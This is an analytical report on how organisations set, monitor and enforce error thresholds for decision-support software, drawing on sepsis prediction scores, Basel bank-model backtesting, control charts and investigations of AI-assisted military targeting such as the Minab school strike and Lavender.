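Finally, staff can change what counts as a case. If a benefits office requires a second reviewer for payments above €10,000, an employee can avoid the review by recording a €12,000 payment as two of €6,000. Leaving a child off a form could similarly lower a household's chance of reaching the default. If each child had an independent 15% chance of scoring 18 or more, a family with three children would have a 39% chance of reaching it. Even honest changes in counting can distort the records. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince grouped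 reports made within 14 days of each other, partly because Allegheny's rules for coding them had changed over time.

### Whether human review excuses bad software

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examines 41 policies and argues that requiring human review can do harm. Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green finds that all three approaches depend on people recognising bad outputs, which most research suggests they cannot do reliably. In London, for example, police judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

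Green argues that the rules then make doubtful software look safe and leave front-line staff to take the blame. After a false facial recognition match led to the arrest of an innocent man in Detroit, the police chief and the software companies blamed the investigators, although the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling let judges use a risk score in sentencing but defended one sentence on the ground that the score had not changed it. Green criticises this ruling too, since there is no reason to provide a score that may never change a decision.

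Green would require an agency to justify its software in writing, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it. If officials trust a system only because they expect staff to override it often, they should improve it or abandon it. Some official guidance instead treats very frequent agreement with the software as a sign that staff have left the decision to it. Applied mechanically, that test would fault Office A as well as Office B and encourage needless overrides.

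The Allegheny study is the best evidence here against Green's pessimism, because experienced staff made better decisions than the faulty scores would have produced, although they stopped fewer than half of the wrong defaults. Green mentions the study briefly but sets it beside research in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgements worse. Unlike many reviewers, the Allegheny staff could also check the records independently, listen to the caller and draw on their experience of working without the score. An officer who has only the software's output could hardly catch errors in this way.

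Green is therefore right that a legal duty to keep a person involved is not evidence that the safeguard works. But approval before launch would not have caught a fault that appeared in live use, and removing the staff would have let more of the software's errors through. Rejecting the software also has a drawback if the county would otherwise dismiss a quarter of its highest-risk reports. An agency could meet most of Green's objection by testing its reviewers before launch and again on live work, with the power to withdraw the software if the reviewers fail.

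## Comparing later performance with the earlier threshold

Some faults, like the one in Allegheny County's tool, appear only in live use, so an organisation has to keep checking whether its software still meets the threshold it set before launch. The hospital board that tolerates one missed patient in five checks this in five steps.

1. Retrieve the acceptance threshold and its test conditions. These include the software version, the cut-off, the wards, the definition of deterioration and the unit of counting.
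2. Measure live performance in the same way. Suppose 100 patients deteriorated last month and the score flagged 74 of them in time.
3. Allow for chance. A score with a true sensitivity of 80% would miss 26 or more of 100 patients in about 9% of months, so one such month is weak evidence of a decline. Two in a row are stronger evidence, because the same score would miss 52 or more of 200 patients only about 2% of the time.
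4. Apply the monitoring limit. If the hospital has written it as a number of misses in a given period, nobody has to argue afterwards about whether 74% is close enough.
5. Carry out the action fixed in advance. The hospital might investigate the cause, restrict the score to wards where it still works, retune it by moving the cut-off, or stop using it.

The hospital should decide early what it will do if the figures are poor. By the time they are, nurses will rely on the alerts, and the managers who bought the software will have a reason to dismiss a bad month.

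### The original Epic sepsis score

In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a score to predict sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a random patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

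Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the score on 38,455 stays at Michigan's university hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At a cut-off of 6, the score set off alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the score flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time, so it added little to what doctors were already doing.

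Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from the second step of the comparison. Epic had identified sepsis partly from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of federal health agencies and left out scores produced after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a less meaningful definition. The study is therefore evidence that Epic's test had measured something less useful to a hospital, not that the score's performance had declined since its release.

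According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher cut-off, which reduces false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses. But a higher cut-off could only have increased the share of patients with sepsis whom the score missed, which was already 67%.

The same cut-off had different effects in Houston. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied two emergency departments there in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, and they describe 6 as Epic's recommended setting.

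| Original score, cut-off of 6 | Michigan, 2018–19 | Houston, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays or visits | 38,455 | 145,885 |
| Share with sepsis | 7% | 3.7% |
| Share with an alert | 18% | 4.9% |
| Share of sepsis cases missed | 67% | 59% |
| Share of alerts that were true | 12% | 31% |

Houston's score looks better on every measure, but its figures count alerts at any time during the visit. About half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun. Excluding those alerts, the score missed about 79% of cases. The two studies also defined sepsis differently, so the table cannot show how much of the difference in results is due to the patients. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a comparison of nine hospitals in which the score did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

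A fixed cut-off can also produce a different workload at the same hospital from one month to the next. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts at the cut-off of 6. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which explains some of this rise. But the total number of alerts also rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

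Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. A hospital can count alerts without waiting to learn who had sepsis, so a sudden rise is a good reason to start a review. It is a weaker reason to switch the score off, because nurses may need warnings most during an epidemic.

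### The revised score

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and stays in four health systems, all of which had retrained it. For each system, they found the cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases. The table also shows the share of patients who would set off an alert and the sensitivity if the patients the study excluded count as missed, both calculated for this report from the paper's figures.

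| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 19% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| Share of alerts that are true | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Sensitivity with exclusions counted as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

No single cut-off would suit all four hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic suggests a cut-off of 25 for initial evaluation. Since a lower cut-off flags more patients, 25 would catch at most 60% of cases at Michigan and at least 60% at the other three. Hospitals that all used 25 would therefore accept different miss rates, probably without knowing it.

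The excluded patients met the definition of sepsis within an hour of evaluation, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on such early scores without a blood count. Excluding these patients is fair when measuring how well the software ranks the patients it can score. But a hospital board that wants to know how many patients with sepsis get no warning should count them, and at Michigan they were nearly a third of all cases.

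The revised version did better than the original on every measure at all four systems, and this time the results supported the developer's figures, with Epic having reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Retraining and agreement on how to define sepsis probably both helped. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the revised score, without showing it to clinicians, on 198,494 visits and stays at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States. Under the research definition they had used to train it, 2.9% of patients had sepsis, the AUC was 0.89 and 11% of alerts were true at a cut-off of 9. Under the definition that American hospitals use for quality reporting, 1.2% had sepsis, the AUC was 0.94 and 7% of alerts were true. Under a third definition, meant for public-health surveillance,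 the AUC was 0.85 and 6% of alerts were true.

The patients and the scores were the same in all three calculations. A hospital that used one definition to accept the software and another to monitor it could therefore see measured performance fall from 0.94 to 0.85 when the software had not changed, or it could miss a real decline.

Tuttle and colleagues tested the version without local retraining at three hospitals in the Boston area, and their results depended even more on the unit of counting. When they took each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86 and there were about six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked repeatedly whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Counting by patient makes performance look better because patients without sepsis usually go home within hours and have less time to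 set off a false alert.

Many hospitals silence further alerts for several hours after a patient sets one off. Wong and colleagues (2026) recommend this to reduce workload, and found that an eight-hour silence substantially reduced the number of alerts. In Boston, however, adding such a silence lowered the AUC to 0.53, close to guessing. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that patients developing sepsis often set off an early alert, which suppresses later alerts that would have been more useful. An acceptance test without the silence would not measure the performance of the system that nurses use.

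### A traffic light for bank models

Bank supervisors have long attached fixed consequences to a monitoring limit. Some banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses. Each day, the model forecasts a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is called a breach. These models need not use AI, but comparing the actual rate of breaches with the expected rate could suit any system with a stated error rate and observable errors.

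The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for bank supervision, sorts models into zones by their number of breaches over 250 trading days, about a year. An accurate model averages 2.5 breaches in that time. The probabilities in the table come from the Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. The middle zone is officially called amber, though many people call it yellow.

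| Zone | Breaches | What the supervisor does | Chance if the true breach rate is 1% | Chance if it is 2% | Chance if it is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | Usually nothing | 89% | 44% | 13% |
| Amber | 5–9 | Requires more capital, rising with each breach | 11% | 53% | 65% |
| Red | 10 or more | Requires still more capital or forbids the model | 0.03% | 3% | 22% |

An accurate model leaves the green zone in about 11% of years, while a model with twice the proper breach rate stays green in 44%. Moving the green zone's limit would reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other. The Basel Committee therefore rejected a single limit and created an amber zone, where the bank can present further evidence about its model.

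The amber penalty roughly makes up for the likely shortfall in the bank's loss forecast while the bank looks for the cause. Five breaches in 250 days suggest that losses exceed the forecast on 2% of days instead of the intended 1%. If losses follow a bell curve, the forecast would need to be about 13% larger to correct this. At five breaches, the multiplier that sets the bank's capital rises by the same proportion, from 1.50 to 1.70. A hospital could similarly add nursing rounds while it investigates a score that has begun to miss patients.

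Under another rule, a day counts as a breach if the bank cannot calculate the loss or the forecast, so the bank cannot improve its record by omitting an unfavourable figure. Hospitals do the opposite when they leave unscored patients out of their sensitivity figures.

If the hospital board applied the same probability rules to 100 deteriorating patients a month, with a tolerated miss rate of 20%, its traffic light would turn amber at 27 misses and red at 36. If the true miss rate rose to 30%, the score would still be green in about 22% of months. These calculations treat cases as independent, but bank losses cluster in a crisis and infections in an outbreak, so a good model may have several bad results together.

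### Control charts

A yearly count can leave a fault undetected for months. Control charts, which factories have used for about a century, plot a measure at regular intervals and raise an alarm when it crosses a preset limit. The next table shows how the choice of limit would affect the same hospital.

| Alarm at this many misses in a month | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a rise in the miss rate to 25% | Average time to detect a rise to 30% |
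|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 18 months | 3 months | 1.3 months |
| 29 | 4 years | 5 months | 1.6 months |
| 33 | over 50 years | 22 months | 3.5 months |

The limit of 33 is close to the traditional choice of three standard deviations above the average. It hardly ever causes a false alarm, but if the miss rate rose to 25%, the score would miss about 110 extra patients before anyone noticed. At a limit of 27, it would miss about 14, but the hospital would investigate needlessly every year and a half. Where a miss can be fatal and an investigation takes an analyst a few days, the lower limit is clearly better. If the alarm switches the score off automatically, a higher limit may be safer.

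A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, detects small, lasting changes more efficiently than a monthly limit because it combines evidence from successive months. Each month, the hospital subtracts a reference value, say 22.5, from the number of misses and adds the result to a running total, which it resets to zero if it becomes negative. Four months with 25, 26, 24 and 27 misses add 2.5, 3.5, 1.5 and 4.5, for a total of 12. None of those months would reach a limit of 29, but an alarm set at 12 would go off in the fourth. The chart and the limit of 29 would both take about five months on average to detect a miss rate of 25%, but the chart's false alarms would be more than ten years apart.

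Organisations can also check the score after every case instead of every month. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* proposes doing this for calibration, and notes that economic forecasters have used the technique for years. More frequent checks create more chances of a false alarm, which the organisation has to allow for.

Limits chosen without such calculations may be crossed too often or too rarely. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting medical AI, includes an example plan with quarterly reviews, under which the hospital must revalidate the model if its AUC falls below 0.72 or the share of patients with the condition shifts by more than 10%. Fixed triggers are a clear improvement on a promise to monitor. But if 10% means a relative change, a ward with 1,000 patients a quarter and a steady rate of 5% would cross that limit by chance in about 40% of quarters.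 If it means ten percentage points, the rate would have to triple to 15% to cross it.

### Why live figures can mislead

Banks know each day's loss by the next day, but other organisations may wait years for an outcome. The Swedish breast-screening trial needed two years of follow-up to count interval cancers, and Allegheny's tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years. By the time such results are complete, the vendor may have replaced the software. In the meantime, the organisation can monitor alert rates, missing inputs and overrides to detect changes, but these don't measure whether patients or families are worse off.

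A good score can also appear to fail because people act on it. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients would deteriorate without help. The score flags 400 of them, and nurses prevent half of those cases. The records then show only 300 deteriorations, of which the score flagged 200. Its apparent sensitivity is 67%, below a required minimum of 70%, although it flagged 80% of the patients who needed help. The share of alerts followed by deterioration also falls, from 30% to 15%. A hospital that relied on these figures might withdraw a score that was helping patients.

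Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity was off by about 40% and the share of true alerts by about 65%, though the model had not changed. They propose adding the prevented cases back:

sensitivity = 1 − missed cases / (recorded cases + prevented cases).

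In the example, this gives 1 − 100/(300 + 200), or 80%. Estimating the 200 prevented cases is difficult because it requires a reliable estimate of how well the treatment works in these patients. If doctors treat the sickest patients first, a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients will understate the benefit. The method also covers only software that makes one prediction per patient, so it would not yet work for a sepsis score that updates every 15 minutes.

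A more direct solution is to withhold the score for a random sample of patients and measure its accuracy on them. This gives a trustworthy answer, but Ansari and colleagues point out that withholding the score becomes hard to defend once it is part of normal care. Monitoring death rates avoids that problem, but deaths can fall because of the season or stay the same because no treatment works. In simulations, a CUSUM designed for this setting became less effective as clinicians' trust in the model grew, and greater trust also worsens the bias.

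Acting on alerts can also make software look better than it is. The research definition of sepsis requires that someone ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient may then count as a correctly predicted case. The four health systems that tested Epic's revised score found no rise in recorded sepsis after the change, which suggests this effect was small there. But all four had previously used the original score, so its alerts might already have influenced the records.

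The same definition leaves out patients with sepsis whom nobody treated. Similar gaps appear wherever an organisation investigates only the cases its software flags. Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims, of which 500 are fraudulent, and its software flags 1,350, including 400 of the fraudulent ones. If staff investigate only flagged claims, they learn that 30% of alerts are correct but nothing about the 100 frauds the software missed. If they also investigate a random tenth of the 8,650 unflagged claims, they should find about ten frauds. That result would be consistent with about 50 to 180 missed frauds in total, or a sensitivity between 69% and 89%, so the 865 extra investigations would not show whether the software meets a threshold of 80%.

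### A river model on other rivers

Inputs can be checked without waiting for outcomes. In a study of river temperature, Yu and colleagues applied software trained at one station on the Columbia River to ten others. It was wrong on about 7% of days at the original station and on 34% to 83% of days at the new ones. The confidence rule with the lowest costs at the original station sent only 8% to 36% of days to an expert at the new stations, where it was never the cheapest option.

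The researchers had added a gate that measured how far each day's weather and river data lay from the training data. If a day was further away than 95% of the training days, the gate set the software's chance of error at 50% or more. It flagged every day at all ten stations without needing any local temperature readings. The researchers assigned a loss of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review. Reviewing every day therefore gave a daily loss of 1, the lowest of the policies at eight of the ten stations.

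That result depends on an expert who is never wrong and has unlimited time. If the expert were wrong 10% of the time, reviewing every day would cost 1.3 on a river that never gets too warm, but about 6.2 on one that is too warm half the time. When the researchers allowed reviews on only half the days, with an expert who was right 95% of the time, the average cost was 1.773, compared with 1.778 for the confidence rule and 1.865 for no review. The gate had correctly detected that the software was facing conditions it could not handle well, but it could not identify which days most needed an expert.

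If the gate flags every case, the expert does all the work and the software is effectively out of use. Yu and colleagues conclude that such a site needs local calibration before it continues using the software. The gate would also fail to flag a change that leaves the inputs looking normal. For example, if a dam began releasing warmer water at the same flow rate, the weather and river data would look normal but the predictions would become wrong.

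### When an update changes the system

Performance figures from before and after a model update may not be comparable. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 healthcare organisations used the revised sepsis score and more than 100 still used the original. A cut-off of 6 on the original score has no fixed equivalent on the revised one, so a hospital that switches needs to set and test a new cut-off, even if its 60% or 80% requirement stays the same. The four health systems in the 2026 evaluation kept calculating the original score in the background after they switched, so they could compare both versions on the same patients.

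The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers agree some updates with it in advance. A predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes, the data and methods for making and testing them, the performance each update must reach, and the risks. Under the plan, the manufacturer can release an update without a new application only if it passes its tests. A change outside the plan may need a new application. *SMART* quotes FDA guidance that manufacturers should also document each change made under a plan.

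Such a plan applies an acceptance threshold to every future version, which prevents a manufacturer from choosing an easier test after seeing the results. But if the plan allows a small loss at each update, those losses could add up to a large one unless it also requires comparing each version with the original. The plan also covers only the manufacturer's changes, but a hospital may change its own cut-off, and performance can fall even when the software stays the same.

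*Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a study by Dolin and colleagues in which only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models had plans for surveillance after release, though some manufacturers may monitor their products without a published plan. Recalls are a poor substitute for monitoring, because a manufacturer usually recalls a device after someone has noticed a fault. A score that misses patients may never attract a complaint, so the absence of recalls does not show that a device is safe.

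### Who may move a threshold

Staff who run a system should be able to move its routing threshold to meet a standard that others have set. If a hospital requires 60% sensitivity and local tests show that a cut-off of 25 catches only 45% of cases, the quality department can lower the cut-off to meet the requirement, provided the nurses have time for the extra alerts. Reducing the requirement to 45% because the nurses are busy may be right, but it means accepting more missed patients, so the board that set the risk tolerance should make that decision.

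A manager could present the opening example's move from cut-off A to cut-off B as retuning to reduce alert fatigue, although it doubles the number of missed patients. Anyone proposing a new cut-off should therefore have to report how it changes both alerts and misses, using the original definition of sepsis and cases that were not used to choose the cut-off. A proposal deserves particular scrutiny if it also changes the definition of sepsis, excludes unscored patients or switches from counting alerts to counting patients, because each of these changes can improve the figures without helping anyone.

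The Basel Committee lets a bank disregard a breach only if it can show that the loss came from a risk its main model does not cover, and that it already holds separate capital larger than the loss. The bank must also notify the supervisor, who can object. A trading desk can also lose the right to use its own model if the model's daily profits and losses differ too much from those the bank gets by revaluing the previous day's closing positions with the new day's market data. To regain that right, the desk must return to the green zone on this test and have an acceptable record of breaches over the past 12 months.

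Hospitals could adopt similar rules for returning a tool to use after a failure, though a full year without a useful warning might do more harm than a shorter silent trial. They also need someone who can act before a committee meets. Wong and colleagues, who studied the 24 hospitals, consider the ability to assess and disable alerts quickly a responsibility of any health system that uses them. A duty manager might be allowed to pause a score or make it more cautious immediately, while any change that would flag fewer patients would need the board's approval. After such a change, the hospital could keep calculating alerts at the old cut-off in the background for a few months to see which patients the new one missed.

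## What investigations of military targeting found

Armed forces publish hardly any figures comparable to the monthly counts of missed patients that a hospital can produce, so most of what outsiders know about thresholds in targeting comes from investigations of strikes that went wrong. These investigations can show how successive safeguards failed and whether they shared a weakness, but not how often the same safeguards succeed.

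If 1,000 wrong targets go through three reviewers who each independently catch 90% of them, on average one gets past all three. An investigation of the resulting strike will find three failures in a row, while the 999 targets the reviewers removed leave no damage to investigate. But if all three reviewers rely on the same faulty records, they will tend to miss the same targets, and as many as 100 could get through. Investigators can often tell whether the reviewers' errors were independent by finding out what each reviewer looked at.

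### The civilian-casualty cut-off

A civilian-casualty cut-off is the expected number of civilian deaths above which a strike needs a higher commander's approval. Planners estimate how many civilians a strike would kill based on the weapon's blast, the type of building and the number of people likely to be nearby. A strike below the cut-off may go ahead without higher approval or further legal steps, according to *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025), a policy note written for an international commission on military AI.

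During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. *The New York Times* reported in July 2003 that they had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that he had approved them all. In the later war against Islamic State, the threshold depended on the target. Peter Gersten, a general who helped run that campaign, said that the threshold for a low-level commander was typically zero, while for someone like Osama bin Laden it would be 30.

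The law of war forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage, but it sets no numerical limit. Dorsey objects that a cut-off for expected civilian deaths replaces this judgement with arithmetic. For example, a cut-off of 10 would require higher approval for a strike expected to kill 12 civilians, even if it destroyed a missile battery about to fire on a city. It would let a junior commander approve a strike expected to kill nine civilians to destroy one parked lorry, which is much harder to justify. Dorsey also warns of anchoring, in which commanders adjust their own judgement around the first estimate they see, and expects AI to make this worse by producing more estimates faster.

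A cut-off for single strikes also does not limit total expected deaths. A force could carry out 100 strikes with five expected deaths each, or 500 in all, without a senior commander having to consider any of the strikes.

Defenders of cut-offs can reply that a cut-off only settles who must decide. A strike below it still has to be proportionate, and without a cut-off, a junior officer might approve a strike expected to kill 40 people. A cut-off that varies with the target also takes some account of military advantage. But sending decisions to senior commanders protects civilians only if they sometimes refuse, and in 2003 Rumsfeld apparently never did. The rule may still have had more effect than the 50 approvals suggest. Planners may have chosen smaller weapons or attacked at night to keep the estimate below 30, and nobody would have recorded those changes as refusals.

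A government can also weaken the safeguard by letting lower ranks approve more uses of force. ProPublica reports that President Trump and his aides lowered the authorisation level for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. Its sources are more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, nearly all anonymous.

### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm, has identified by name 157 people killed, including 123 children. Iranian state media put the death toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

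The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, published in September 2026, gives the fullest account of how this happened. It draws on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. The Pentagon had not released the inquiry's report, which the officials said had been nearly complete for months.

The school building had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that by 2016 a fence separated the school from the compound and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Outsiders can check these facts, but they have to rely on the officials' account for most of the rest of the sequence.

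Some American intelligence analysts noticed the changes, the officials said. The newspaper also cites a June 2026 Bloomberg report that one analyst spotted them as early as 2019 and logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets. In late February 2026, the administration demanded an overwhelming attack, which left less time to settle the target list. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In past conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but with Maven much of that work took minutes.

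US Central Command, which carried out the strike, had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. Nobody from such a team reviewed the site. The officials blame both the cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning. These reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, and it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

The officials said some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Anyone who expects a warning will take its absence to mean the data are current, which is a form of automation bias. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government is mainly responsible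 for the data, but that users often come to expect something different from what the contract says.

Palantir's reply does not explain why users misunderstood the product, though it may be right about the contract. A test of the whole mechanism, with a few outdated records planted among the targets, could have exposed the misunderstanding before the war. One unnamed person said that after the strike Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target, and that it has already caught some anomalies. Outsiders cannot tell how well the function works without figures for missed errors and false warnings.

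### Warnings that commanders overrode

CNN's reporting from July 2026 complicates this account. Three unnamed sources said the targeting databases did contain warnings that intelligence on Iranian sites was years out of date. According to Antena 3's *CNN: Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian version of the report, a senior officer had to approve any target with such a warning before it could be added to the list. Two of the sources said senior commanders gave that approval for "expediency", according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Central Command declined to comment.

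If both accounts are true, the personnel who relied on Maven to catch old data and the commanders who saw the warnings may have been different people, but no published finding confirms this or rules it out.

Analysts had tried to update thousands of records before the war. Aydogan (2026) relays in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* that they started with mobile and more threatening targets and left many fixed sites unverified. CNN's sources said fixed sites had a low priority because they do not move. But a building's use can change. The analysts ranked targets by the danger of leaving them alone but did not consider the danger of hitting the wrong place. An old record of a building in a town would rank much higher on a list that considered both.

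Earlier accounts blamed people. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported preliminary findings that outdated targeting data may have caused the strike, and The Washington Post (2026) reported a probable intelligence error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argued that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake because it can process far more information than analysts, who had failed to recognise changes in satellite images and missed public information about the school.

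The later reporting partly contradicts this, since at least one analyst did notice the changes. But the reporting also partly supports it, because software that compared the target list with the 2019 note or a public map might have caught the error. No procedure brought this information to the people who approved the strike.

### Which threshold could have fired

Several checks might have stopped the strike. The Decoder describes target vetting, an optional review of the intelligence behind a target. Albergotti describes another check, in which reviewers who notice something odd in the last day or two before a strike can ask for software to compare old and new images.

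| Check | What would have set it off | What happened at Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the data | A record past a certain age | Senior commanders overrode the warnings, according to CNN's sources |
| Civilian-casualty cut-off | A high estimate of civilian deaths | The database listed a military site, so the estimate was probably low |
| Review by civilian-harm staff | A decision to involve them | Nobody involved them |
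| Target vetting | A request from the command | Unclear whether anyone requested it |
| Comparison of old and new images | A reviewer's suspicion | Unclear whether anyone requested it |
| Software confidence | An uncertain identification | The label came from a database, so there may have been no identification to doubt |

*When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from Just Security, explains why the ordinary reviews were so weak in this case. Officers who believed the building was an unoccupied military facility could have expected few civilian deaths, and a lawyer who relied on the same classification would not have discovered the error. A similar failure occurred in 1999, when American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map.

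The age of the data triggered the warning, whether or not anyone suspected that the building was a school. If CNN's sources are right, this threshold worked and the failure was in the human step that followed. One possible reason is that there were too many warnings to act on, since many records were more than ten years old. If, for example, 500 of 1,000 targets carried a warning and a senior officer spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take about 83 hours. An officer with one day would have to drop targets, find help or approve some without checking them properly.

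A stricter rule could have kept every such target off the list until an analyst had checked a recent image. That would probably have protected the school, but it would have made the first attack smaller or later. The AutoPractices toolkit recommends that political and strategic leaders settle such trade-offs before development. According to CNN, commanders in this case made the trade-off in a hurry by overriding the warnings.

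The overrides could also matter legally. Just Security, writing before the CNN report, considered it unlikely that commanders would be criminally responsible for a war crime unless someone had specifically warned them that the classification was wrong. A general warning about old data is not that specific, but it makes a claim of ignorance less convincing. UN investigators, however, found reasonable grounds to regard the strike as a war crime and said that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

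There was also no monitoring limit that required a halt after the strike. As Brian Hudson argues in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Such a rule might have suspended strikes on every site with equally old data until someone had rechecked those sites.

Cohen's unnamed sources say that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although other commanders were still launching strikes and could have used the information. They also say nobody ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence. But a US official told CNN that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage. The official said the inquiry's findings, submitted in April, needed more work because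 the failures went back years.

### Reports from Gaza

In Minab, the software passed on a label that people had assigned years before. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham in which six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described software that produced such labels itself. They said that a system called Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

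The officers said the army approved wide use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a random sample of several hundred people and found that the system was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were there by mistake. If staff had checked 300 people and found 270 correctly marked, for example, sampling error means the true rate could have been as low as about 87%. The sample also cannot show whether 90% was good enough, because that depends on what happens to the people wrongly marked. The published account does not state whether anyone had set an acceptance threshold before seeing the result.

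The figure would also apply only to the cut-off in use at the time. The officers said the number of targets changed with the cut-off commanders set for counting someone as a Hamas operative, and that a broader definition brought in police and civil defence workers. Suppose 900 of the first 1,000 people above the cut-off are militants. If commanders lower the cut-off to add another 1,000 people, of whom only 600 are militants, overall accuracy drops from 90% to 75%. The earlier sample could not be used to measure this drop, so each new cut-off would need its own test.

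The officers said the human check was very short. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. This check would catch a woman the software had marked by mistake, but it could not distinguish a male militant from a male police officer or a man with a similar name. The 90% figure also covered only whether people belonged to a militant group, not whether they were at home when a bomb fell. The officers said some strikes hit houses when the target was elsewhere.

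Dorsey quotes one of Abraham's sources as saying that officers could accept 20 civilian deaths for each Hamas member without special permission. *The New York Times* separately reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. Before the war, the limit had rarely been above ten. The newspaper also reported a daily cap of 500 civilians at risk across all strikes, which lasted two days. A daily cap limits the total risk from strikes that each fall below the per-strike limit, but a legal scholar told the newspaper that officers might read it as a quota to reach.

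The Israeli military denied the central claims about Lavender. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. It also said it judges proportionality strike by strike. It acknowledged to *The New York Times* that it had changed its rules of engagement after the attack, but said they were lawful.

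The evidence for looser civilian-casualty limits is therefore stronger than the evidence for 20-second checks, which rests on Abraham's unnamed sources. A rule that requires independent examination also does not rule out officers spending 20 seconds on it in practice. The military could largely settle the question by publishing when analysts opened and approved each case and how many they rejected.

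### The Patriot inquiries of 2003

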